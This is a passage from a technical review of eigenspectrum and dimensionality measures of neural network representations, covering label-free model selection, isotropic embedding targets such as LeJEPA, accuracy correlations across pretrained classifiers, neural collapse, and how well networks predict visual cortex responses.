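| Method and hyperparameter varied | Selected with labels | Selected by entropy rank | Selected by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
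| VICReg, invariance weight | 68.2% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

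Selecting by entropy rank lost 0.4 percentage points on average and never more than 1.4. Selecting by α did about as well in most rows but occasionally failed badly. The 32.3% result deserves little weight, because the same network did well elsewhere, reaching 74.0% on CIFAR-100. A failed ImageNet probe seems a more likely cause than poor features. Without that row, selecting by α still lost 2.8 points on average.

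The results were similar when Garrido and colleagues pretrained on iNaturalist, a dataset of 8,142 plant and animal categories. For VICReg's covariance weight, the network selected by entropy rank reached 36.9% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for the one selected with labels and 25.4% for the one selected by α. Selection by α had a slight edge over entropy rank in one setting, where they probed the embeddings instead of the features and averaged over the datasets other than ImageNet. It did better in five of nine comparisons by small margins, but worse in two by much larger ones. That average includes Food-101, where every selected network scored exactly 75.0%, so that evaluation was probably faulty.

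They also plotted accuracy against α directly and found that it did not tend to improve as α approached 1. When they computed α from the embeddings, accuracy tended to improve as α fell toward 0, the value that also maximizes entropy rank. Part of the problem is that the eigenvalues of collapsed embeddings plateau and then drop, so they do not follow a power law.

Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Some full-rank networks were degenerate, and on a dataset of car models the best VICReg network did not have the highest rank. They also warn against using rank to compare different training methods. In their own results, for example, SimCLR's embeddings had a low rank, yet its best network came within 0.1 points of VICReg's on ImageNet.

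### Variation that carries no information

A high rank can be misleading because rank counts every direction in which the features vary, whether or not the variation is useful. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) observe in *LiDAR* that a linear map can give features almost any spectrum, and that even a random network can have a high effective rank. Penalties against collapse may cause a network to fill its spare dimensions with arbitrary variation.

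Their score, also called LiDAR, compares two kinds of variation. It treats each image as a class of its own and generates many altered versions of it, using the alterations from training. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the average embeddings of different images and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance among versions of the same image, plus a tiny constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues of

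$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2} .$$

Suppose three uncorrelated directions each have a total variance of 1 over the altered images. In two of them, 90% of the variance is between images and 10% is between versions of the same image, while in the third, all of it is between versions of the same image. The covariance spectrum is flat, so the entropy rank is 3. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 9, 9 and 0, so its score is 2. Rescaling a direction multiplies both kinds of variance by the same factor, so the entropy rank can change but LiDAR stays the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant.

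Thilak and colleagues took networks trained with the same method but different hyperparameters and compared their ranking by each score with their ranking by ImageNet probe accuracy. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. Besides SimCLR and VICReg, they tested I-JEPA and data2vec, which train a network to predict the features of hidden parts of the input.

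| Method | Entropy rank, original images | Entropy rank, altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, systematic search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR did best in four of the five rows. Random search is the harder test, because in a systematic search over one hyperparameter the others usually have well-tuned values already. In random search, the entropy rank of altered images gave the best overall ranking, but the network it ranked first had 53.4% accuracy, when the best available had 69.0%. The network LiDAR ranked first had 61.2%, or 66.9% when LiDAR was computed from the averaged copy of the encoder that I-JEPA uses as a teacher.

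The usefulness of entropy rank can also change during training. For VICReg, entropy rank's τ fell from 0.45 after 20 epochs to 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81. In I-JEPA, entropy rank rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank, so maximum rank would have been a poor criterion for when to stop training.

LiDAR's correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative, particularly for VICReg's high-dimensional embeddings, so the VICReg results in the table use the encoder's features instead. LiDAR also depends on the choice of alterations, which makes training methods difficult to compare. For instance, if training randomly changes colours, LiDAR will discount directions that encode colour, even though identifying flowers may require them.

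*Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) describes a score that combines a measure of how learnable the features' clusters are with the features' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface they occupy. It also mentions Diff-eRank, which extends rank-based evaluation to large models.

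### Comparing models from different methods

People who download pretrained models usually want to compare different training methods, a use that Garrido and colleagues warn against. Arputharaj and colleagues tested this use with 32 self-supervised vision models on six datasets. Public repositories rarely include the projector, so they computed the scores from the encoder's features. Entropy rank predicted accuracy reliably on only two datasets, with rank correlations of 0.41 and 0.62. On the other four, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.33 and were not significant. They left α out of this comparison because it was unstable in their full collection, which consists mostly of supervised models.

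Two other measures did better. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, correlated positively with accuracy on all six datasets, at 0.37 to 0.89. Intrinsic dimension correlated negatively on five, at −0.46 to −0.88. A network can have both a high stable rank and a low intrinsic dimension, because a curved surface described by few coordinates can extend through many linear directions. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 32 models, some of them closely related.

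### The case for a flat spectrum

Balestriero and LeCun argue that features should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has equal variance in every direction and therefore α = 0. They assume the eventual task is unknown and the total variance is fixed. For linear probes, they compare features with unequal eigenvalues to features that span the same directions with equal eigenvalues.

They prove that a flat spectrum minimizes the total variance of the weights estimated by ordinary least squares, but this does not reduce the prediction error. With N examples and label noise of variance σ², the error variance of the kth weight is about $\sigma^2/(N\lambda_k)$, and for a fixed sum of eigenvalues the total is smallest when they are all equal. But the prediction error multiplies each weight's error variance by λ_k, so each direction adds σ²/N regardless of its eigenvalue. Because both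 sets of features span the same directions, least squares makes identical predictions from them.

The spectrum does matter with a ridge penalty, because a penalty of strength r removes a fraction $r/(\lambda_k + r)$ of the signal along direction k. Balestriero and LeCun prove that every uneven spectrum produces more bias than a flat one on at least one task. The table shows how much signal the penalty removes with 1,000 directions, an average eigenvalue of 1 and r = 1.

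| Location of the task's signal | Flat spectrum | 1/n spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Direction 100 | 50% | 43% |
| Direction 1,000 | 50% | 88% |
| Average over all directions | 50% | 71% |

The flat spectrum is better in the worst case, and on average if tasks are equally likely to depend on any direction. The 1/n spectrum is better for any task that depends on one of the first 133 directions. If the chance that a task depends on direction n is proportional to 1/n, the average loss is 29% for the 1/n spectrum and still 50% for the flat one. A weaker penalty would reduce every loss without changing which spectrum is better for each task.

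They also prove that an isotropic Gaussian minimizes the main bias term for a nearest-neighbour classifier and an upper bound on the bias for kernel methods. The task enters the nearest-neighbour formula only as a constant multiplier, so the formula gives no advantage to features whose leading directions match the task. This result therefore does not remove the need for an assumption about tasks.

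The case for α near 1 rests on different assumptions. The benign overfitting result assumes infinitely many features, which rules out a flat spectrum because its total variance would be infinite. With a finite number of features, the convergence theorem of Agrawal and colleagues favours a flat spectrum, and their error bound is a reason to avoid small α in practice only if the leading directions contain the signal needed for downstream tasks. Both sides agree that very steep spectra are bad. They disagree about exponents from 0 to 1, where the best choice depends largely on which tasks the features will be used for.

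### Flat targets in practice

The LeJEPA training method aligns different views and adds a penalty called SIGReg, which projects each batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard Gaussian. If every projection matched, the embeddings would be isotropic and Gaussian. A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's training loss correlates strongly with probe accuracy. If so, the loss could serve as a label-free score, and no separate measure of the spectrum would be needed.

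LeJEPA's features are not flat, so its good results do not show that flat features are best. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the participation ratio of its embeddings stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout training. Partly collapsed embeddings can also easily satisfy its penalty, SIGReg. When they optimized batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of 64 dimensions, the test underlying SIGReg accepted every batch as isotropic Gaussian. It still accepted 90% of batches that used only 32 dimensions.

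Larger batches helped, but more projections did not. When 48 of 64 dimensions are in use, the true variance along a random direction itself has a variance of about 0.010. With 256 images, sampling error alone produces a variance of about 0.008, enough to hide the difference. With 1,024 images, the variance from sampling error falls to 0.002 and the test detects the collapse.

Das and Chaudhari also object to the isotropic Gaussian target, because a target that is optimal in the worst case may not be optimal for natural tasks. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Aligning different views conflicts with this independence because it tends to give ambiguous images shorter embeddings. Das and Chaudhari designed a penalty that controls lengths and directions separately. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg reached 78.9%. The new penalty reached 80.0%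 when it also enforced independence between length and direction, and 81.0% when it didn't. A refined version called PolarReg reached 78.8% on the full ImageNet with a large vision transformer, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA.

Despite the paper's title, these results do not favour a 1/n spectrum. PolarReg still pushes directions to be uniform. Das and Chaudhari prove that if lengths and directions both match their targets, every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix without centring) lies within $2/\sqrt{d}$ of 1. For 256 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between 0.875 and 1.125, so the spectrum is almost flat. They relax the Gaussian shape of the distribution but barely change the target for the spectrum.

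The same distinction applies to other alternatives. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists recent proposals to replace the isotropic Gaussian with rectified Gaussians, Gaussians on a subspace, or a uniform distribution on a sphere. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) uses spherical embeddings. Like the isotropic Gaussian, a uniform distribution on a sphere has equal variance in every direction, so it keeps α at 0, whereas a Gaussian confined to a subspace has no variance in some directions.

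## Spectra and accuracy across pretrained image classifiers

Public libraries contain dozens of pretrained image classifiers with known accuracy, so researchers can compute a spectral measure for each one and correlate it with accuracy. More accurate classifiers use more dimensions in some studies and fewer in others. These studies count dimensions instead of fitting α, so they are only indirect evidence about whether α should be near 1.

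### Fifty-two ImageNet models

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each network and computed the participation ratio of every layer, under the name effective dimension. If $d_1$ is the value for the first layer and $d_L$ the value for the last, total compression is

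$$C = \log\frac{d_L}{d_1} .$$

A network that goes from 100 dimensions to 10 has C = −2.3.

Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so Yadav also calculated partial correlations, regressing both accuracy and the spectral measure on the logarithm of the parameter count and then correlating the residuals.

| Measure | Raw, ImageNet images | Partial, ImageNet images | Partial, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
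| Output effective dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| Lowest dimension in any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The headline figure of 0.75 comes from CIFAR-10 images. On the images the networks were built to classify, the partial correlation is 0.67, not far above the 0.61 for the number of layers.

Output dimension and compression correlate with accuracy in opposite directions, although both depend on $d_L$. This can happen only if accurate networks also have much higher dimensions in the first layer. Compression may therefore partly reflect how different architectures begin processing an image. The lowest dimension in any layer also correlates negatively with accuracy, so the sign of the correlation depends on the layer, even with the same networks and the same measure.

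### Does accuracy produce the dimension?

Yadav uses "output" to mean the final representation before the classifier, but the paper does not list the exact layer for each architecture. Training pushes this representation to separate 1,000 classes, so a wide spread of variance could be a result of accuracy.

Suppose a network maps all images it cannot tell apart to the same feature vector, and the resulting vectors are evenly spaced. If it separates all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its participation ratio is 999 and its accuracy is 100%. If it merges similar classes into 500 pairs and picks at random within each pair, the ratio is 499 and the accuracy is 50%. The participation ratio predicts accuracy perfectly here, but only because both depend on how many classes the network can distinguish. The argument applies less directly to CIFAR-10 images, which have only ten classes, but the features a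 network computes for them may still reflect how well it learned to separate the ImageNet classes.

Yadav argues that the relationship is causal, based on experiments with three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the last hidden layer raised its dimension and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But the correlation across the 52 models has the opposite sign. Noise also damages the features directly, so the higher dimension may be a side effect. In ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the dimension from 9.8 to 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. DenseNet121 lost 75.7 points, so the pooled correlation depends heavily on that one network.

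In the reverse experiment, Yadav kept only the leading principal components of the same layer. This reduced the dimension without improving accuracy, so it does not show that lower dimension helps. With nine components, one fewer than the number of classes, the three networks lost at most 0.15 points of accuracy, but with eight they lost 2 to 3 points.

### Neural collapse

That number has a geometric explanation. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The features of each training image converged toward the average for its class. The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible. The final layer's weights lined up with these averages, and the network came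 to choose the class whose average was nearest to the image's features.

With C classes, the fully collapsed arrangement has exactly C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal, so its participation ratio is 9 for ten classes and 999 for 1,000. Because these eigenvalues are equal, a fully collapsed classifier cannot have a 1/n spectrum, however accurate it is.

Test accuracy rose during this extra training in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 points. But on ImageNet it fell by 1.0 point for a ResNet and 2.7 points for a DenseNet. Papyan and colleagues also found that the networks became more robust to adversarial inputs, but they did not separate the effects of collapse and longer training.

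Partial collapse can raise or lower the participation ratio, depending on the number of classes. The table below assumes that the class averages are evenly spaced and that the variance within classes is spread equally over 100 other directions.

| Share of variance between classes | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.7 | 80 | 176 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 33 | 364 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 16 | 842 |
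| 100% | 1 | 9 | 999 |

Tighter classes lower the ratio when there are two or ten classes and raise it when there are 1,000. If tighter classes also go with higher accuracy, the correlation between dimension and accuracy should be negative for two or ten classes and positive for 1,000.

Results for text classifiers fit this prediction. When Yadav trained eight language models to label sentences as positive or negative, output dimension correlated with accuracy at −0.96. The most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43. With four models and a three-class task, the correlation was −0.94. Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69 for 15 generative language models, but it is between output dimension and compression, not accuracy, and the formula for compression includes output dimension.

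Eleven networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Their dimensions ranged from 1.9 to 4.2, and the listed values correlate with accuracy at 0.98. All are below nine, which suggests that a few differences between classes dominated the variance. If so, spreading the class averages more evenly would raise the dimension toward nine. But a ResNet-18 in this group had a dimension of 4.1, while the ResNet-18 in the noise experiment had 9.8. Yadav does not explain the difference.

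Outside image recognition, effective rank can also rise with the number of classes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined TabPFN, a network that classifies rows of a table, on 49 datasets. The effective rank of a late layer had a correlation of 0.64 with the number of classes. It averaged 31.7 for datasets with more than three classes and 21.1 for the rest, which is far above C − 1 for those smaller tasks. Many finished networks are probably also far from full collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse after a standard amount of training on two image and two text datasets.

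### Low dimension on a curved surface

Yadav's results conflict with an older study, and the number of classes cannot explain why, because both used ImageNet classifiers. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 networks and found that *lower* dimension went with better accuracy. The correlation between dimension and test error was 0.94 overall and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

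Their measure was intrinsic dimension, which allows for curved surfaces. They estimated it from the distances between each image's features and those of its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds x with probability

$$x^{-d} .$$

The median ratio is therefore 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten. The method needs no eigenvalues.

Ansuini and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions between about 12 and 25 in the last hidden layers. In VGG-16 the intrinsic dimension was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance. Random Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix, and therefore the same eigenspectrum, had a far higher intrinsic dimension, so the eigenspectrum does not determine the intrinsic dimension. Accurate networks could therefore have more linear dimensions but fewer intrinsic ones, as Arputharaj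 and colleagues found among self-supervised models.

Intrinsic dimension also changed with depth, rising in the early layers and falling in the later ones. An untrained VGG-16 did not show this pattern, whereas the number of principal components followed a similar curve before and after training. In a small network trained on digits with randomly shuffled labels, intrinsic dimension rose toward the output. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier work in which, with noisy labels, the dimension of the final layer fell and then rose as the network began to overfit.

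The 0.94 correlation still has weaknesses. Eight of the 14 networks were VGGs and five were ResNets, and the most accurate ResNets were also the deepest. The sample held only about 2,000 images from 1,000 categories, so an image's nearest neighbours often had to come from other categories, and the estimate may partly reflect how similar categories are positioned relative to one another.

### Predicting failure on new classes

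Compression that improves accuracy on familiar classes may hurt generalization to others. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for measurements on familiar images that could predict performance on unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

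Their main measures describe the cloud of features that each class forms. They project the clouds onto random subspaces and find the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate them at least half the time. Theory relates this number to three properties of the clouds:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})} .$$

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, and R is their spread relative to their centres. Utility, Ψ, ranges from 0 to 1. It is low when a network has compressed the clouds without making them much easier to separate.

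A smaller D makes the training classes easier to separate, but it predicted worse results on new classes, as did a smaller Ψ. In five architectures, D's correlation with accuracy was 0.68 to 0.95 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.12 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10 itself, according to slides by Chou and colleagues. The ordinary participation ratio of each class was also a good predictor. Chou and colleagues suggest that heavily compressed networks rely on too few features, which are specialized for the classes they were trained on.

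Untrained networks also have high-dimensional clouds but generalize poorly, so comparing dimensionality makes sense only among trained networks of similar accuracy. When the classes stayed the same but the images were corrupted, for instance with noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance.

Experiments on neural collapse support the same conclusion. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that ResNet-18 layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar images but transferred worse to new classes. However, the relationship with transfer depends on which images researchers use to measure collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that stronger collapse on the new dataset is associated with better transfer. The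 two findings are compatible because a linear probe benefits when the classes it has to separate form tight clusters.

Chou and colleagues then tested their markers on 20 pretrained ImageNet architectures, each available with older weights and newer ones that are more accurate on ImageNet. When D and Ψ were both clearly higher for one set of weights, they predicted that set would transfer better to nine other datasets. Their results table covers 14 architectures, and 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were right. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, apparently over all 20 architectures.

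A simpler baseline, always choosing the older weights, does much better and would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The markers' whole advantage over this rule comes from one architecture, a wide ResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer weights. They did badly on the two largest vision transformers, with one of nine predictions correct for one model and four of nine for the other. Other markers, including collapse and participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76% alone or in pairs. The newer weights often come from different training recipes, so the markers may mostly detect a change of recipe that also happens to hurt transfer.

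### Tests for a correlation across models

Models from one family share a design and often a training recipe, so they are not independent observations. In ten of Yadav's 13 families, accuracy varies by less than 7 points, compared with almost 28 points across all 52 models. The 95% confidence interval around the partial correlation of 0.75 would run from about 0.59 to 0.85 if the models were independent, but from about 0.30 to 0.92 if each family counted as one observation. A convincing study would show that the correlation also holds within families.

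Researchers should also fix the layer and the measure before they look at accuracy. Someone who tries ten unrelated measures has a 40% chance of finding at least one correlation with p < 0.05 by luck. Layer choice can matter just as much. In the 40-model robustness analysis by Kong and colleagues, choosing the layer differently cut the correlation by more than half.

The hardest test is predicting results for models left out of the fit. Yadav reports which measures a fitted model relied on most, but not how well it predicts accuracy for a model family excluded from the fit. Even a true partial correlation of 0.75 would reduce the typical prediction error by only about a third compared with using parameter count alone. Chou and colleagues came closer to a proper test, because they found their rule in small networks and applied it to separately trained ones. Such a test also needs a simple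 baseline, as the success of always choosing the older weights shows.

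## Dimensionality and the prediction of visual cortex responses

Researchers also judge a network's features by how well they predict activity in visual cortex. Layers with a higher participation ratio often predict it better, perhaps because cortex uses many dimensions, or only because such layers are more flexible predictors. Measurements of cortical spectra do not show which explanation is right, because the exponents range from about 1 to almost 2 depending on species and method.

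### The encoding test

In an encoding test, researchers show the same images to a network and to an animal or person. They collect the network's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the brain's responses in a matrix Y, with a column for each recording site. In monkeys, a site is usually one neuron or a few neurons near an electrode. In people, it is usually a voxel, a small cube of tissue whose blood oxygen level functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks. On a set of training images, the researchers find the weights B that minimize

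$$\lVert XB - Y \rVert^2 + r\,\lVert B \rVert^2 ,$$

then use them to predict the responses to new images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or the squared error as a share of the responses' variance.

Layers often have far more units than the experiment has images. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) kept every unit, often about a million per layer, but had at most 3,200 images. Countless sets of weights then fit the training responses exactly, and the ridge penalty r favours those with small weights.

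*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) used this test to compare layers by their participation ratio. Layers with higher ratios tended to predict responses better, both in monkey inferotemporal (IT) cortex and in human fMRI data. Higher ratios were also associated with better learning of new image categories, which agrees with the transfer results of Chou and colleagues. These findings contradict a common view that visual cortex reduces dimensionality at each stage until only the dimensions relevant to behaviour remain.

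Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell (2024), in *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex*, studied the cloud of features that each object category forms in 492 networks. The networks that best predicted human fMRI responses seemed to have high-dimensional clouds that were still well separated, so they could distinguish categories while preserving the differences between images of the same category.

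Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point to the same pattern in three sets of results from different groups, based on recordings from monkey IT cortex, human auditory cortex and mouse entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. The test score rose roughly with the logarithm of the participation ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount to the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this pattern reflects a general property of regression rather than of cortex.

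### The advantage of a flexible predictor

Their objection is that a layer with more effective dimensions gives the regression more independent patterns to combine, so the regression may fit better regardless of what the layer represents. Scoring on new images removes the part of this advantage that comes from overfitting, because weights that only fit noise in the training images will predict responses to the test images poorly. The number of units also seems to matter little. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), it correlated only moderately with scores in V4, a middle stage of visual cortex (r = 0.46), and not significantly with scores in IT.

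Having too few dimensions limits prediction. If the brain's responses had a 1/n spectrum over 1,000 directions, a linear map from ten features could explain at most 39% of their variance, because the ten leading directions contain no more than that. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* makes a similar argument for auditory cortex. In its results, dimensionality also correlated with prediction, but it did not explain the differences between models.

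### Spectrum and alignment

Canatar and colleagues used the regression theory of Bordelon and colleagues to work out when extra dimensions help. Let W_i be the share of the response variance that lies along the layer's ith principal direction, so that the W_i sum to 1. After training on p images, the expected error on new images is

$$E(p) = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(p) ,$$

where E_i(p) is the error per unit of response variance along direction i. It depends on the layer's eigenvalues, the ridge penalty and p, but not on the brain. The W_i describe target alignment, with the brain's responses as the target. A participation ratio summarizes only the eigenvalues, so it cannot determine the error by itself.

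As an example, suppose three layers have 1,000 directions each and the regression uses no ridge penalty. In layers A and B, the first 100 directions have variance 81 and the other 900 have variance 1. Layer C has a flat spectrum.

| Layer | Participation ratio | Response variance in first 100 directions | Error, 100 images | Error, 180 images | Error, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 123 | 90% | 35% | 18% | 7% |
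| B | 123 | 50% | 108% | 82% | 34% |
| C | 1,000 | Any | 90% | 82% | 50% |

Layers A and B have the same dimensionality, but with 180 training images B's error is more than four times A's. Layer C has eight times as many effective dimensions, yet its error equals B's. Which of B and C is better also depends on the amount of data: C has the lower error with 100 images, and B with 500. Canatar and colleagues saw a similar reversal in ResNet-18, where one layer had the lowest error of those plotted for IT after training on few images and the highest after training on many.

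They checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks. The recordings covered V1 and V2 responses to 135 textures, and V4 and IT responses to 3,200 images of objects. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely, with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2.

The formula also let them combine the eigenvalues of one layer with the alignment of another. A trained ResNet-50 predicted IT better than an untrained one, and nearly all the improvement came from alignment. The untrained network's eigenvalues decayed much faster, but substituting them for the trained network's hardly changed the error. Alignment was also the main reason that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than standard ones.

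The spectrum mattered more in the comparison of early and late layers as predictors of V1. The eigenvalues of early layers gave lower errors than those of late layers, whichever alignment they were paired with. This result rests on little data, since the training set was 60% of 135 textures, or 81.

Layers with equal errors can still fail in different ways. Canatar and colleagues write the error as

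$$E = R\sqrt{D} ,$$

where D is the participation ratio of the terms W_iE_i and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. A high D means that the error is spread over many directions. Training lowered R but raised D in V2, V4 and IT, so the trained networks made smaller errors along more directions.

When Canatar and colleagues used every unit, the participation ratio did not correlate strongly with error in any of the four areas. Elmoznino and Bonner had first reduced the activations, either by averaging each channel over all image positions or with principal components. When Canatar and colleagues averaged the channels too, they found a fairly strong relationship in IT, much like the one Elmoznino and Bonner reported. That result is therefore reproducible, but it may hold only for reduced activations. The averages generally predicted brain responses worse than the full activations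 did, so averaging must discard useful information. The ridge penalty was also tiny for the full activations but tuned for each layer's averages, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

### What a good score can show

Schaeffer and colleagues developed their criticism while studying networks that learn path integration, the tracking of one's position from one's own movements. Other researchers had used regression scores to argue that such networks are excellent models of mouse entorhinal cortex. That area contains grid cells, which fire when the animal is at the points of a hexagonal lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned it, but grid-like units appeared only with training targets designed to produce them.

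Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in a later opinion piece, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, that selecting networks by these scores mostly rediscovers which features suit linear regression. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. In the ResNet-50 comparison, however, the improvement from training came from alignment with the recorded responses, which depends on the brain as well as the network. The criticism therefore goes too far if it implies that scores depend only on the spectrum. Still, alignment does not show that the network computes those responses the way the brain does.

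Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one, using behaviour instead of brain recordings. Their data were 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. They fitted a linear map from each of 20 networks to these judgments and used each fitted network to simulate new judgments. They then refitted all 20 networks to each set of simulated judgments and checked whether the network that had generated the set scored best.

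Even with 4.2 million simulated training judgments, the correct network was identified less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, it was identified less than half the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not help, so the number of fitted weights was not the main problem. Networks were harder to identify if the linear map had changed their geometry a lot or if their features had high effective dimensionality after fitting.

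A more restricted map made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices much less accurately. Avitan and Golan warn that their results do not show how severe the problem is for brain recordings. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for such recordings. Matching individual units to individual neurons may distinguish mechanisms better than a linear map, but it may predict responses less accurately, and the right compromise remains unclear.

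Scores that involve no fitting have a different weakness. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which pairs of images evoke similar responses in each. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that when two people were compared this way, reducing one person's data to ten principal components left the score almost unchanged. This may help explain why Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, could reduce each network to the dimensions it shared most with other networks, fewer than ten, with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. If leading directions dominate the measure, a stable score is weak evidence that the other directions are irrelevant.

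### Exponents in networks and cortex

*Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex* (Townley and Bonner, 2024) measured eigenspectrum exponents in the layers of convolutional networks trained on a variety of tasks. Networks with lower exponents were better models of visual cortex, as one would expect if having more effective dimensions improves these models. The exponent never fell below 1 across channels or at a single image position, but it could be much lower for the full activation map.

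They also built untrained networks whose weights had a power-law spectrum. Lowering the weight exponent lowered the activation exponent and improved predictions of brain responses, but the activation exponent stopped falling at 1, even when the weight exponent was far smaller. In these results, 1 is a lower limit and not necessarily an optimum. If slower decay always improves predictions and the exponents of channel spectra cannot fall below 1, the best models will have exponents near 1 whether or not cortex does.

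Experiments that control the exponent offer some support. In the macaque study by Kostousov and colleagues, the network's units predicted neuronal responses somewhat less well as the exponent rose. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* also cites work by Prince and colleagues, in which regularizing networks to balance expressiveness and robustness improved their match to human visual cortex.

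The spectrum of human visual cortex is steeper than 1/n. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* analyses fMRI data from eight people who each viewed up to about 10,000 photographs several times. Its method, cross-decomposition, resembles the cross-validated analysis of the mouse recordings but measures shared variance on images that were not used to find the directions. The spectrum followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.6 over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank.

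V1, V2, V3 and V4 had similar spectra, so dimensionality did not clearly grow or shrink between these stages. A frontal region that responds only weakly to images showed a similar decay, at about a tenth of the amplitude, so the shape of the spectrum may not be specific to vision.

The researchers conclude that the dimensionality of visual cortex has no clear upper bound short of its number of neurons. This may be true of the number of directions that carry reliable information, but not of the participation ratio. An infinite power law with α = 1.6 has a participation ratio of only about 4.5, and its first 27 directions contain 90% of the variance. If the power law holds from the first rank, human visual cortex is low-dimensional by this measure, which Elmoznino and Bonner applied to networks. "High-dimensional" thus means a long tail of reliable directions in the cortex literature and an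 even spread of variance in the network literature.

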